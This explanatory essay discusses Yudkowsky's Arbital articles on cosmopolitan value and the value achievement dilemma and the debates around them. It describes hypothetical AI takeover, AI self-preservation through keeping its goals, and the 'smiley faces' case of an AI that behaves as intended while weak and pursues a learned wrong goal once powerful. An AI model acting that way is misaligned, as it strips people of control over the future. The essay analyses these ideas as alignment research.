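# Arbital's articles on cosmopolitan value and the value achievement dilemma

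## What are the two Arbital articles, and what do they assume?

Arbital was an explanatory wiki where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about AI alignment between 2015 and 2017. AI alignment is the problem of creating AI systems that are good to run. Most of the wiki's writing on alignment concerns technical difficulties, but two short articles discuss what a good long-term future would contain and how life on Earth might get there.

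In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky argues that a galaxy full of strange, non-human lives could be worth as much as our own, but that an AI with arbitrary goals would not produce such a galaxy. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* asks how intelligent life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value, with or without AI. It also requires that any alternative to aligned AI be easier or safer, and that its success open a clear path to a good future.

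### Arbital and the state of the two pages

Yudkowsky pitched Arbital to a programmer in 2014, and the two started work in January 2015. *Arbital postmortem*, the programmer's history of the project, describes the aim as a better Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages in a sequence to suit what each reader already knew. They mainly wanted to explain AI safety. They moved to mathematics in 2016 because they doubted that a site full of Yudkowsky's writing on AI would win general acceptance, but found that almost nobody would write the intuitive explanations of mathematics that everyone wanted to read. At the project's peak, about a dozen people wrote regularly. A shift towards online debate failed to revive the project. The team split up in 2017, and the programmer closed the company and arranged to hand the software to MIRI.

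The old site then decayed until it barely loaded. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the writing on AI alignment appears, worked with MIRI to copy the public pages onto its own wiki and announced the move on 20 February 2025. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words of the text. LessWrong also published a reading guide, for which its staff picked about twenty articles as the most engaging and valuable. The list includes *Pivotal act*, about actions that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later, but not *Cosmopolitan value* or *Value achievement dilemma*. The staff noted that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI had endorsed the selection, so the omission doesn't show what Yudkowsky thought of the two articles.

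Both articles are slight. *Cosmopolitan value* has five paragraphs, which Yudkowsky last edited on 11 January 2017. The dilemma article is longer and rougher. Where it credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a claim about the long-term fate of intelligent life, it still contains the unfilled notes "find a citation—CFAI? PtS?" and "cite Superintelligence". It also states its central question inconsistently. Its one-line description in the LessWrong revision history asks how life can achieve "most" of its potential value, while the body asks for "an acceptable proportion". Arbital's *Complexity of value* comes closest to giving a figure, using 90% of the potential, or even 20%, as an example of an adequate amount.

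Text copied from LessWrong's *value achievement dilemma* can lose its bullet lists, which contain the dangers, the hopeful routes and both halves of the test. The copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same material, includes these lists.

### "Value" as a placeholder

Both articles rely on the word "value" without defining it. Arbital uses the word as a variable that stands for whatever the speaker hopes, or ought to hope, that intelligent life from Earth will ultimately bring about. One speaker might use it to mean human flourishing and another to mean fun.

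The device is meant to let people postpone the argument over which ends an AI should serve. Two people who disagree about ends will run into much the same engineering problems if each sets out to build a powerful AI. Each has to specify the chosen end in a form the machine can act on, keep the machine's preferences stable while it rewrites its own code, and have some way to recover if the specification turns out to be wrong. They can work on these problems together without first agreeing on ends. Arbital calls the postponed argument the value selection problem and lists it as a separate part of the value achievement dilemma, alongside AI alignment and the problem of making smarter humans.

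This doesn't imply that all opinions about ends are equally good. People do talk each other out of positions, and some aims are useless as a basis for cooperation. If Alice wants to own the whole world and would still want it after any amount of reflection, Bob and Carol have no reason to help her. Value is also different from the goal that programmers write into an AI, though the two are easy to confuse. When an AI's internal goal is to carry out checked instructions, its builders succeed if the resulting world is good by their own standard. If it isn't, they have failed, even if the outcome perfectly matches the AI's internal rules for following orders.

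Arbital gives five main candidates for what "value" might mean. Reflective equilibrium identifies value with what people would want if they knew more facts, thought for longer, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. The "standard desires" view names things that people already prize, such as truth, love, beauty and challenge, perhaps extended to forms that would suit nonhuman minds. People who hold this view usually accept that reflection might correct the list, but they don't expect it to overturn the list.

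"Immediate goods" are the answers people tend to give when they first meet the question, such as "cure cancer" or "don't turn the world into paperclips". They make poor ultimate standards, since a world could meet both demands and still be dreadful. Deflationary error theorists hold that talk of rightness can't be rescued and that AI programmers are just doing what they want. They would still prefer not to become paperclips, so in practice they want something close to the immediate goods. The last candidate is a simple purpose, where only one thing matters and everything else is either a means to it or a distraction. Arbital's example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who told a Singularity Summit that the only proper goal of any agent was to get better at compressing its sensory information.

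The placeholder works well for the first four, but slightly less well for a simple purpose. Somebody would still have to build an AI that cared about the purpose and went on caring, but a simple purpose would be easy to write down, which would remove much of the difficulty that occupied Yudkowsky.

Arbital also names two views that the placeholder may not honestly cover, because on either view the project of aligning an AI's values is misconceived. According to the first, moral internalism, every sufficiently powerful mind will come to pursue the same end, which is also the right one, so advanced AIs would need no aligning. The second is AI rights. Someone with this view expects all AIs to have desires of their own, expects no AI to gain enough of an advantage to wipe out humanity or stop others from building AIs, and thinks a good outcome is one where everybody is free to pursue their own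 ends and trade. This view matters for *Cosmopolitan value*, where Yudkowsky argues with someone who asks why AIs shouldn't be left to build whatever civilization they like. That person sounds a good deal like a believer in AI rights, and so may not accept the terms Yudkowsky uses in his reply.

A reader with some knowledge of the field correctly objected that philosophers use "moral internalism" for something quite different. The survey article *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* gives the simple version of the standard view: if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then necessarily she is at least somewhat motivated to do it. This view doesn't predict which moral judgements a powerful mind will reach, or whether it will make any, so an AI that never thought in moral terms could ruin the planet without contradicting it. The reader asked for a new phrase, a warning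 note or a proper account of the options. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* concedes the point about usage and coins "universalist moral internalism" for the claim that what is right must, by definition, motivate any mind that understands it.

### The ideas that both articles take for granted

Arbital's pages rely on one another by design, which is partly why these two can be so short. They rely most on the orthogonality thesis, which directly denies that intelligence brings good goals with it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, with minor exceptions, how intelligent a mind is places no limit in principle on what it ultimately wants, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If an alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Arbital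 argues that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without being twisted or defective.

This is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which ones engineers are likely to build. It allows for a kind AI as much as a monstrous one. If it is true, we can't count on a badly made AI becoming kind just by becoming clever.

Bostrom's thesis is meant to hold even for a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* similarly defines superhuman AI as AI that would beat the best human at all or almost all tasks. It would do the best research and write the most successful novels. A program that could only beat everyone at chess would fall far short of this definition.

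The stock example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal is the paperclip maximizer. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips; the fuller version weights each paperclip by the number of seconds it lasts. Such an agent would turn a city into paperclips if it could and saw no better use for the materials. A comment on the page explains that the phrase covers any AI whose goal is some way off from what humans prefer and which therefore leaves a world just as worthless to them. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* has since switched to the term "squiggle maximizer", meaning an AI that fills space with tiny molecular squiggles. It also records Yudkowsky's later statement of the lesson he had intended. In his story, the AI's makers try to give it some other goal, but its internal processes settle on an arbitrary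 one.

Arbital defines a paperclip as a configuration of matter that is worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Paperclips are therefore worthless by definition, but whether a real AI with a misdirected goal would leave behind nothing of worth is a separate and harder question.

Orthogonality alone wouldn't make alignment difficult if goodness could be specified in a page of code. Complexity of value is the further claim that it can't be. An AI that had to do right without further human guidance would need to contain a large amount of information about what is right. Arbital illustrates this with a programmer who asks an AI for "worthwhile happiness". The AI proposes a universe tiled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another correction, a human in a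 simulated paradise. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and what a good one is. Each correction introduces a preference that the earlier ones didn't imply.

The companion claim is that value is fragile. Suppose an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes and an AI had 950 of them. The AI might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious and have the experience.

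Arbital's case for this claim rests mainly on a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure. The items don't appear to reduce to one another. For example, a sufficiently powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom, even though people who seek one often seek the other. This is suggestive, but according to Arbital, nobody can establish the claim for certain without first settling what kind of thing goodness is. The claim also covers only goals that programmers write by hand. It doesn't cover an AI that learns what people want by observing them, although according to the same page, the examples such an AI learns from might leave some vital detail ambiguous.

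On the question of which wants should count, both articles draw on extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B, and giving him box A wouldn't help him. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* builds this idea into an account of what the word "right" means. On this account, a person's present values are a first approximation that better information, more arguments and more self-knowledge can correct.

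Fred would agree at once if someone opened the boxes. Other extrapolations go much further, and Yudkowsky allowed that some would be incomprehensible to the person whose volition they were. He wanted an AI to be far more reluctant to act on a distant "do this" than on a distant "don't". He also thought people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. *Cosmopolitan value* needs long-range extrapolation, since it appeals to what we would think of an alien civilization if we really understood it.

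The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that probes launched from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries it out of range. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts this at about 4 × 10²⁰ stars and estimates how much life they could support. Solar panels around one star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human-equivalent mind might need 10¹⁶, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second. Dividing the two gives 10²⁶ lives per star, though the page uses "at minimum" 10²⁵. If each star lasts a billion years, the total is at least 10⁵⁴ years of life at full quality.

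The calculation is, as Arbital says, "extreme handwaving". But even if the estimate is a trillion times too high, the total would still be far larger than anything that could ever happen on Earth.

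## If alien and machine lives can be valuable, why not let AI choose its own future?

"Cosmopolitan" literally means "of the city of the cosmos". In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky uses the word for a tolerant outlook toward beings and customs we find strange at first, and gives two accounts of it.

The first account relies on extrapolated volition and holds that, on reflection, we would come to care about more than we do today. An alien civilization might look so bizarre that we would find almost nothing in it to appreciate. But if we understood it properly and made an effort to widen our concern, we would think its galaxy worth as much as ours. The account requires both, and getting the facts right would give us only the understanding.

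The second account needs no theory of ethics. People have often met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and only later come to care about them and learn that they had good things of their own. Looking back, we call this moral progress. A cosmopolitan learns from this history to accept in advance that other beings may live valuable lives, even if those lives are hard to understand. But every past case involves other humans, whose brains work much like those of the people who misjudged them, so this history, though good evidence about unfamiliar people, is much poorer evidence about unfamiliar kinds of mind.

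Someone who has taken this lesson to heart will tend to distrust anybody who doesn't want AIs to build whatever civilization they like, because that sounds like chauvinism on behalf of carbon-based life. Yudkowsky has the alignment researchers reply that their critics would fail an "ideological Turing test", because the critics couldn't state the researchers' view well enough to pass for one of them. The researchers have read the same science fiction, in which humans mistreat friendly AIs. They would be happy with a galaxy of non-organic beings who enjoyed life in ways no human could understand. But they don't expect a paperclip maximizer to produce one, and they think a critic who understood what it did produce would be as horrified as they are. On this view, the two sides agree about how far moral concern should extend and disagree about what would happen.

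Yudkowsky suggests calling the claim behind that prediction the "fragility of cosmopolitan value". The thesis is that agents with random utility functions (rules that rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them) wouldn't use the cosmic endowment in ways that achieved even "a tiny fraction of the achievable value". On this view, we would reach the same verdict even if we knew exactly what was going on and judged it as generously as we could. How closely a real AI's goals would resemble random ones is a separate question.

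### Three futures

On the cosmopolitan view, a strange machine civilization that enjoys its life is clearly valuable, even without human bodies, human art or any pleasure that a human could share. A universe of paperclips is not, because nobody in it enjoys anything, and understanding it better wouldn't reveal any hidden value.

*Cosmopolitan value* doesn't discuss a future containing only humans, but by its standard such a future could be very good, because human lives are valuable. It would fall short if people kept it human by shutting out or enslaving other minds whose lives would also have been worth living.

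The test covers only what a future contains, not how it came about, so a delightful machine civilization might have begun by killing every human. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates two worries in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. One is that AIs will kill people and take their property. The other is that AIs will gain power and steer the future towards something worthless, which they might do without breaking any law.

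Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they fill their garages with paperclips at their own expense. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. But they also work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and come to own most of the future by fair means. Everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith still considers this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different kind of wrong from murder or invasion, and that preventing it wouldn't justify the same violence. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer commits both wrongs, so we can't tell from our horror at it how much we mind each one.

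### From "Value is Fragile" to Soares's parables

Yudkowsky had been answering the same critic since at least 2009. In *Value is Fragile*, a blog post from that year, the critic imagines a galaxy of agents quite unlike us who take great interest in their own goals, and asks why we should bind the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky replies that such a galaxy would be a success, but that it won't come about unless the goals that shape the future inherit, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards humans use to revise them.

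The post supports this by removing one part of human value at a time. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single superb experience forever. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend or made a discovery, but not care whether it had really done either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious and able to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

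These cases show that some single omissions would ruin the future. Yudkowsky didn't claim that every omission would, and most of the defence is in earlier writing rather than in the post. When a later paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, was announced on LessWrong, a commenter objected to the boredom example, pointing out that an efficient agent does seek novelty while it has a lot left to explore. Another replied that this was like saying efficient agents feel hunger whenever they need to eat. An agent can look for new things because they are useful and stop once they aren't, whereas people want some novelty for its own sake.

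The post also explains why a cosmopolitan can't simply let AI choose its own future. Changing human morals for the better requires a standard of improvement, which Yudkowsky argues is physically present only in our brains. If nothing with power over the future wants it to be wonderful and strange, there is no reason to expect that it will be.

The short conference version of the later paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), addresses people who think that "constraining" our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and then use them as the starting point for further reflection. That reflection could lead the AI to conclusions its makers hadn't foreseen.

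Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, an answer to the website Edge's annual question, gives the argument a more philosophical form. David Hume noticed in 1739 that philosophers slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Yudkowsky infers that an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs don't. A mind that prefers a happy, diverse intergalactic civilization to a universe of paperclips contains a step that ranks the first above the second. We can imagine a slightly different mind in which that step ranks them the other way, and intelligence alone won't correct it. Yudkowsky adds that silicon minds needn't be slaves to carbon ones forever, but that someone may have to build the preference for a cosmopolitan future into the first sufficiently advanced AI.

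Nate Soares of MIRI returned to the subject in 2023 with *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, arguing mostly through two parables. In the first, humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who cheerfully explain that they would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in the corpses, but will trade because the humans are too strong. When the humans ask whether sentient beings don't all naturally respect one another, the drones say no, "that's a you thing."

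In the second scenario, two engineers reassure themselves that their AI won't be obsessed with one simple thing. The AI destroys all life on Earth and the young alien civilizations it reaches, then fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the result is complex in the technical sense, but nobody is watching and the AI feels nothing.

Soares distinguishes selfish tastes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream, from inclusive ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy. Soares is worried about losing the inclusive tastes, which are just as much a fact about us, but critics hear a demand that AIs share the selfish ones. The post deliberately states this position without arguing for it at length, so its parables clarify the claim but aren't evidence for it.

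### Do Hanson and Sutton only disagree about the facts?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, disagreed with Soares in the comments. A later LessWrong post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, reprints much of the exchange. Christiano accepted that AIs wouldn't hold cosmopolitan values by default, but thought that Soares had misunderstood the opposing view and that the argument relied mostly on sterile examples. People recoil from paperclips because they are dull, he argued, but real AI goals might be as odd and varied as any that evolution produces. In that case, he felt, humans and AIs could have been in each other's positions, and we owe the AIs some consideration.

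Soares replied that he meant the puppet shows for exactly this case, since they are neither simple nor repetitive. Christiano thought they still swayed readers because the AI's values sounded silly and it killed everyone in the process. Another reason is that Soares stipulates an empty theatre. With an appreciative audience and no killing, the result would be close to the strange machine civilization that Yudkowsky already welcomes. So a lot depends on whether AI-built futures would contain anyone who could enjoy things, and neither Soares nor Christiano offered much evidence on that.

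Soares had named the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton as people who wrongly expect whatever smart AIs choose to be good. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson counts as "genes" anything in us that shapes how our descendants behave, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, love, music, law and liberty, which they will pass on to the AIs they help build. He argues that this makes them our descendants, and that natural selection doesn't favour creatures that fight their own descendants for being strange.

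The claim about inheritance is a prediction, and Yudkowsky disputes it. If Hanson is right, much of the worry goes away. But AIs could learn to work well in a human economy without coming to want what humans want. The appeal to natural selection is weaker. It runs into Hume's gap again, because what selection favours doesn't settle what anyone ought to favour.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AIs, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable, though it might go well or badly. He argued that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

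Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard the successors as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to dread. Sutton dislikes the feeling that humans are entitled to the future because they were here first, and fears that people who each want to dictate the future will end up fighting. In the February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton also opposed centralized control of AI based on fear and called for decentralized cooperation.

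Patel answered that kinship isn't very reassuring, since Nazis were human and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He added that parents don't plan their children's careers in detail but do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. By the end their views were fairly close, with Sutton agreeing that teaching general principles was reasonable and adding that change should be voluntary.

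None of this requires AIs to converge on cosmopolitan values. Christiano asked Sutton directly, and reported that Sutton would rather hand the future to uploaded human minds than to powerful AIs, all else equal. In Christiano's account, Sutton's main objection is that alignment would in practice be an attempt to run a society of slaves. They therefore disagree about how much control is decent, as well as about what AIs will do. Yudkowsky's reply works against someone who would be content with a future of paperclips only because they haven't pictured it properly, but it doesn't answer Sutton's objection.

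### Might an AI care about us slightly?

Christiano's other argument concerned survival. Humans care a little about weak creatures getting what they want, and Christiano guessed that we would collectively spend more than a millionth of our resources on it. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Christiano questioned how they could be so sure that the next kind of highly intelligent mind would have a million times less kindness than ours, the only kind we have seen. Selection would hardly work against kindness that uses so few resources, and a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

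Soares called this trait "pseudokindness" and doubted that it would save us. An AI that granted people's wishes could leave only the most careful wishers alive and well. An AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans have the trait in the required form. Given five dollars to satisfy the wishes of all the fish, Soares might do it, but would rather spend the money helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

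Christiano found this an odd picture of helping. Most people would try something else if they learned that the creatures they were helping hated the proposed help. You don't need a perfect theory of someone's extrapolated volition to notice that they don't want you to kill them. Soares partly conceded, and moved towards thinking that a misaligned AI might warp humans instead of killing them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different difficulty. An AI might start with something like our idea of kindness and then lose it through reflection, as it replaced "existing", "agent" and "preference" with concepts it found more useful. It might end up kind to some idealized human-like thing that we wouldn't recognize as human. Habryka expected this process to be so chaotic that even two humans might reach different conclusions. Christiano doubted that reflection would strip people of nearly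 all their concern for those who already exist.

Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, because Soares and Habryka didn't give enough support for near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness at all. But his argument barely affects the thesis about cosmopolitan value. By Arbital's count of 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, a trillionth of the cosmic endowment is 400 million stars. That would be enormous wealth for everyone now alive, but it would leave the other 99.9999999999% to the AI's own purposes.

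### Whose reflection sets the standard?

Habryka's point is also a problem for Yudkowsky's first account of cosmopolitanism, which depends on what "we" would value on reflection. If people would come to value different things, there may be no single set of values for it to rely on. And however widely human concern spreads, humans remain the source of the standard, in that an alien's life counts because we would come to appreciate it.

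Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this. Everyone has to judge by some standard, and a person who gives up human values to be open to all minds is acting on another human value. This is a fair answer about where our standards come from, but it doesn't settle who should have a say.

Carlsmith takes up that second question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky asked the programmers of a powerful AI to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity instead of just their own, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons plausibly cover AIs with different values, if we already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally. It would be prejudice to leave them out because they aren't human. The more tempting reason, that their values would make the future worse by our lights, would also let the programmers leave out most of humanity. Carlsmith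 still wouldn't tolerate sadists or murderers, and concedes that someone has to draw the lines using values that not every mind shares.

Moral realists, who believe in objective facts about value, have another reply. An essay from the research organization Forethought argues that if such facts exist and conflict with what we want, then on most views we should follow the facts. If they don't exist, reflective AIs would just produce an improved version of human values. The second claim assumes the AIs start from human values, which we can't take for granted according to the fragility thesis.

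In 2024 Bostrom suggested that there may be a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail across the whole cosmos. In a very large universe, other civilizations have probably built superintelligences, which would belong to this host. If we are living in a simulation, its makers would belong too, and so might the gods of religious tradition. Bostrom recommends humility towards whatever norms such beings share, and thinks a superintelligence of our own could help us discover and follow them.

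For the proposal to work, the civilizations would have to exist, care about distant places and agree with one another, although messages between them might take thousands of years. We would also have to be able to find out what they had agreed. Even then, a cosmopolitan wouldn't have to defer to them, because respecting strangers' lives doesn't require obeying the strongest strangers. If paperclip maximizers had won most of the cosmos, their treaties would be its prevailing norms. We might be wise to keep those treaties, as the humans in Soares's parable are wise to trade with the Ant Queen, even though the paperclips would still be worthless.

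### Are "random utility functions" the right worry?

The fragility thesis concerns agents with random goals, but nobody builds AI by picking goals at random. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Commenters on the LessWrong post about slightly nice AIs mainly complained that the original debate overlooked this. One thought Soares and Christiano had argued about all possible minds when they should have discussed the small subset that engineers are likely to build first. Another noted that a model trained only to predict text reproduces roughly the range of kindness found in books and on the internet, and that further training to be helpful and harmless seems to increase that kindness.

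This is a serious objection to the thesis as Yudkowsky worded it. The preference for a varied and wonderful future appears throughout human writing, although in 2009 it could seem to exist only in human brains. Human writing also covers boredom, friendship and the difference between helping someone and only feeling helpful. A system that has learned from that writing probably has all these concepts.

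The commenters gave several reasons why an AI may still not want them. Human kindness ranges from Buddha to Stalin, so an AI that inherited some point on that range might not care about people at all. Humans spend far more money on eating animals than on protecting them. Competition between AIs could also wear away any small concern that didn't help them gain resources.

Yudkowsky's Edge answer already described an AI that learns the wrong goal from human examples, rather than having a random one. Programmers show the AI pictures of smiling people, labelled as good outcomes. While the AI is weak, it makes people smile and seems to work as intended. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky later said that something like kindness might be fairly common among evolved creatures, but put the chance of it arising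 in AIs trained by current methods at about zero.

So the fragility thesis can still hold without the word "random", but it becomes harder to defend. Yudkowsky has to show that an AI whose values came mostly from human sources would still bring about a future with nearly no value if those values were slightly wrong. The smiley faces illustrate how that might happen, but a learner that knows only smiles has far less information about happiness than one that has read what people say about it. Still, a model's pleasant behavior today doesn't show what goals it would have after gaining power and thinking for a long time.

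One commenter called this the alignment stability problem. A mind with a single dominant goal has reason to protect that goal, but nobody knows what values a mind with a mix of human-derived goals would eventually settle on, and humans don't live long enough to find out from their own case. The commenter expected people to first build AIs that follow instructions, which would give humans a chance to intervene before the machines' values settled.

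## Does the long-term future have only a few stable outcomes?

It would matter less which values an AI settled on if people could always change them later. Arbital's article on the value achievement dilemma gives an argument that they probably couldn't. In numbered form, it runs:

1. Intelligent life from Earth has two possible stable states, extinction and superintelligence.
2. Our civilization is bound to enter one of them eventually.
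3. A sufficiently advanced agent will very probably keep its goals, or at least its rules for revising them.
4. So if life becomes superintelligent, the goals in charge at that point will shape the future for as long as physically possible.
5. Those goals will achieve either a great deal of value or almost none.

Extinction is stable because new intelligent life would be unlikely to evolve on Earth, especially if humans had wrecked the ecosphere while dying out. A superintelligent civilization would presumably spread through the universe, and it's hard to see what could end it after that.

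The fifth step doesn't follow from the others. If goals are permanent, a mediocre future would last just as long as a splendid one. The fragility thesis from *Cosmopolitan value*, that wrong goals would lose nearly all the value, supports half of the step. But Arbital gives little reason to think that roughly right goals would achieve nearly all of it.

The article names three dangers. Careless people, or much less probably malicious ones, might create a misaligned AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. Engineered viruses might kill so many people that the survivors die out before developing advanced technology. Rival powers with nanotechnology might fight a war that ends all life. The viruses and the war would lead to extinction, while the AI would lead to a superintelligent future with nothing of value in it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, makes the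 same distinction, pointing out that an AI could kill every human without ending the civilization that humans began.

### Where the idea comes from

The initials in Arbital's unfilled citation notes stand for two of Yudkowsky's early works, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on how to design a benevolent AI, and *The Plan to Singularity*. The two-state idea appears plainly in Yudkowsky's later chapter (2008) in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so that is the citation to use.

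The chapter compares modern civilization to a pen balanced on its tip. Once the pen leans, gravity pulls it further over, and smarter systems would similarly find it easier to make themselves even smarter. A dead planet is also stable, but no similar pull draws a species towards extinction, because there is a wide gap between nearly extinct and extinct. So extinction is permanent but not strictly an attractor. Yudkowsky admitted that the argument had holes, since minds have motives and don't end up in one state or the other at random.

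Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the other work in Arbital's notes, describes two attractors, extinction and astronomical capability. But it describes them for a "wise singleton", a single, patient decision-maker that has no rivals and takes great care over existential risk. Our civilization is nothing like that, so Bostrom's version gives only limited support to a claim about where we will end up.

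### Could civilization stay in between?

The argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". If a civilization had a 1% chance per century of leaving its present condition, for better or worse, it would have about a 50% chance of having left after 69 centuries, and over millions of years it would almost certainly leave. But the chance may not stay constant. If a regime got better at protecting itself and halved the chance every century, the chance that it would ever leave would stay below 2%.

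A global dictatorship is the obvious candidate for such a regime. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how a dictator might secure power for ten years, use those years to find ways to stay in power for twenty more, and get advanced AI within that time. AI could then enforce the regime's rules indefinitely. If the regime relied on superintelligent AI, it would still fit Arbital's scheme, although its value could fall anywhere between the extremes. A regime that permanently banned advanced AI would be a true third state if nobody ever evaded the ban and no alien civilization arrived.

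*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, describes another middle outcome, in which AIs take control of the future but keep humanity alive on a small share of the resources because they give up very little by doing so. It depends on the slight kindness that Christiano thought possible, and it would likewise leave nearly all of the cosmic endowment to the AIs' own purposes.

### Do advanced agents keep their goals?

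The argument for stable preferences is that a powerful agent with nearly any goal has a reason to keep it, because the outcome it wants is more likely if it goes on pursuing it. For example, a paperclip maximizer that could rewrite itself to want staples would have a reason to refuse, because it would predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips. In Arbital's version, an agent might still change many of its particular wants and keep only its rules for deciding when to change them.

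This gives an agent a motive to protect its goals. Digital minds would also be better able to protect theirs than we are, because they could make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places and check later versions against the original.

Neither the motive nor the backups would prevent every kind of change. Another post, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, points out that an AI might reflect on its goals and keep learning, which can change what a goal refers to. For example, an AI might discover that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. If its goal were to protect humans, it would then protect a different set of beings, though nobody had rewritten the goal. Restoring an old copy would undo the change but also discard what the AI had learned since.

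Competition creates a separate problem, because the mix of values in a population can change even when no member's values do. In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith set aside technical alignment and asked what would happen if people could give AIs whatever values they liked. If some values help their holders gain power, those holders will control more and more of the future.

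Carlsmith separates this from cases where competition leaves everyone worse off. In a race to colonize space, each side might burn a vast amount of energy to arrive first, though all would prefer to go slower. Arms races work similarly. He is fairly optimistic about these cases because everyone involved would gain from an enforceable deal, and better technology may make such deals easier.

In the harder cases, what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Under this assumption, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can copy its every move, gather the same resources, and behave differently only when using them, so good values are no handicap. The assumption could fail if some agents, like locusts, want only to grow and consume as fast as they can. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy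 for something else, even paperclips, would refuse to do that and might fall behind. A deal wouldn't help, because burning the galaxy is what the locusts want.

Good agents might also lose because they refuse to lie or because they have to protect frail humans. Of these examples, value drift matters most for Arbital's third premise. Keeping goals fixed takes effort, and agents that don't mind what their successors want can put that effort into expanding. Agents may also come to want power for its own sake after long pursuing it as a means, and competition would favour those that did. So even if every advanced agent had a motive to keep its goals, the goals that governed the future might still change.

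How much value competition would destroy depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk put the chance that they do at about 80%, and so expected uncontrolled locusts to destroy only about 20% of the value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about this. He thinks the best futures would probably need strong limits on competition, but the limits frighten him too, because a power able to suppress locusts could also suppress growth and dissent.

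A locust future may not be worthless either. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build the spaceships they need. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, many of them would be conscious. Carlsmith compares this future to nature today, which some people love and others think is mostly suffering.

### Would a surviving future be close to the best?

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, many people who expect superintelligence think outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing, depending on whether we align AI. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that this view leaves out most of what could go wrong. He distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from flourishing, which is how good we should expect the future to be if we survive. He counts a successful takeover by misaligned AI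 as a failure to survive, even if it leaves some humans alive.

Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving and surviving futures are on average worth 10% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average surviving future from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If the chance of survival is 95% and the average value is 5%, the ratio rises to 361, and with 99% and 1% it reaches 9,801.

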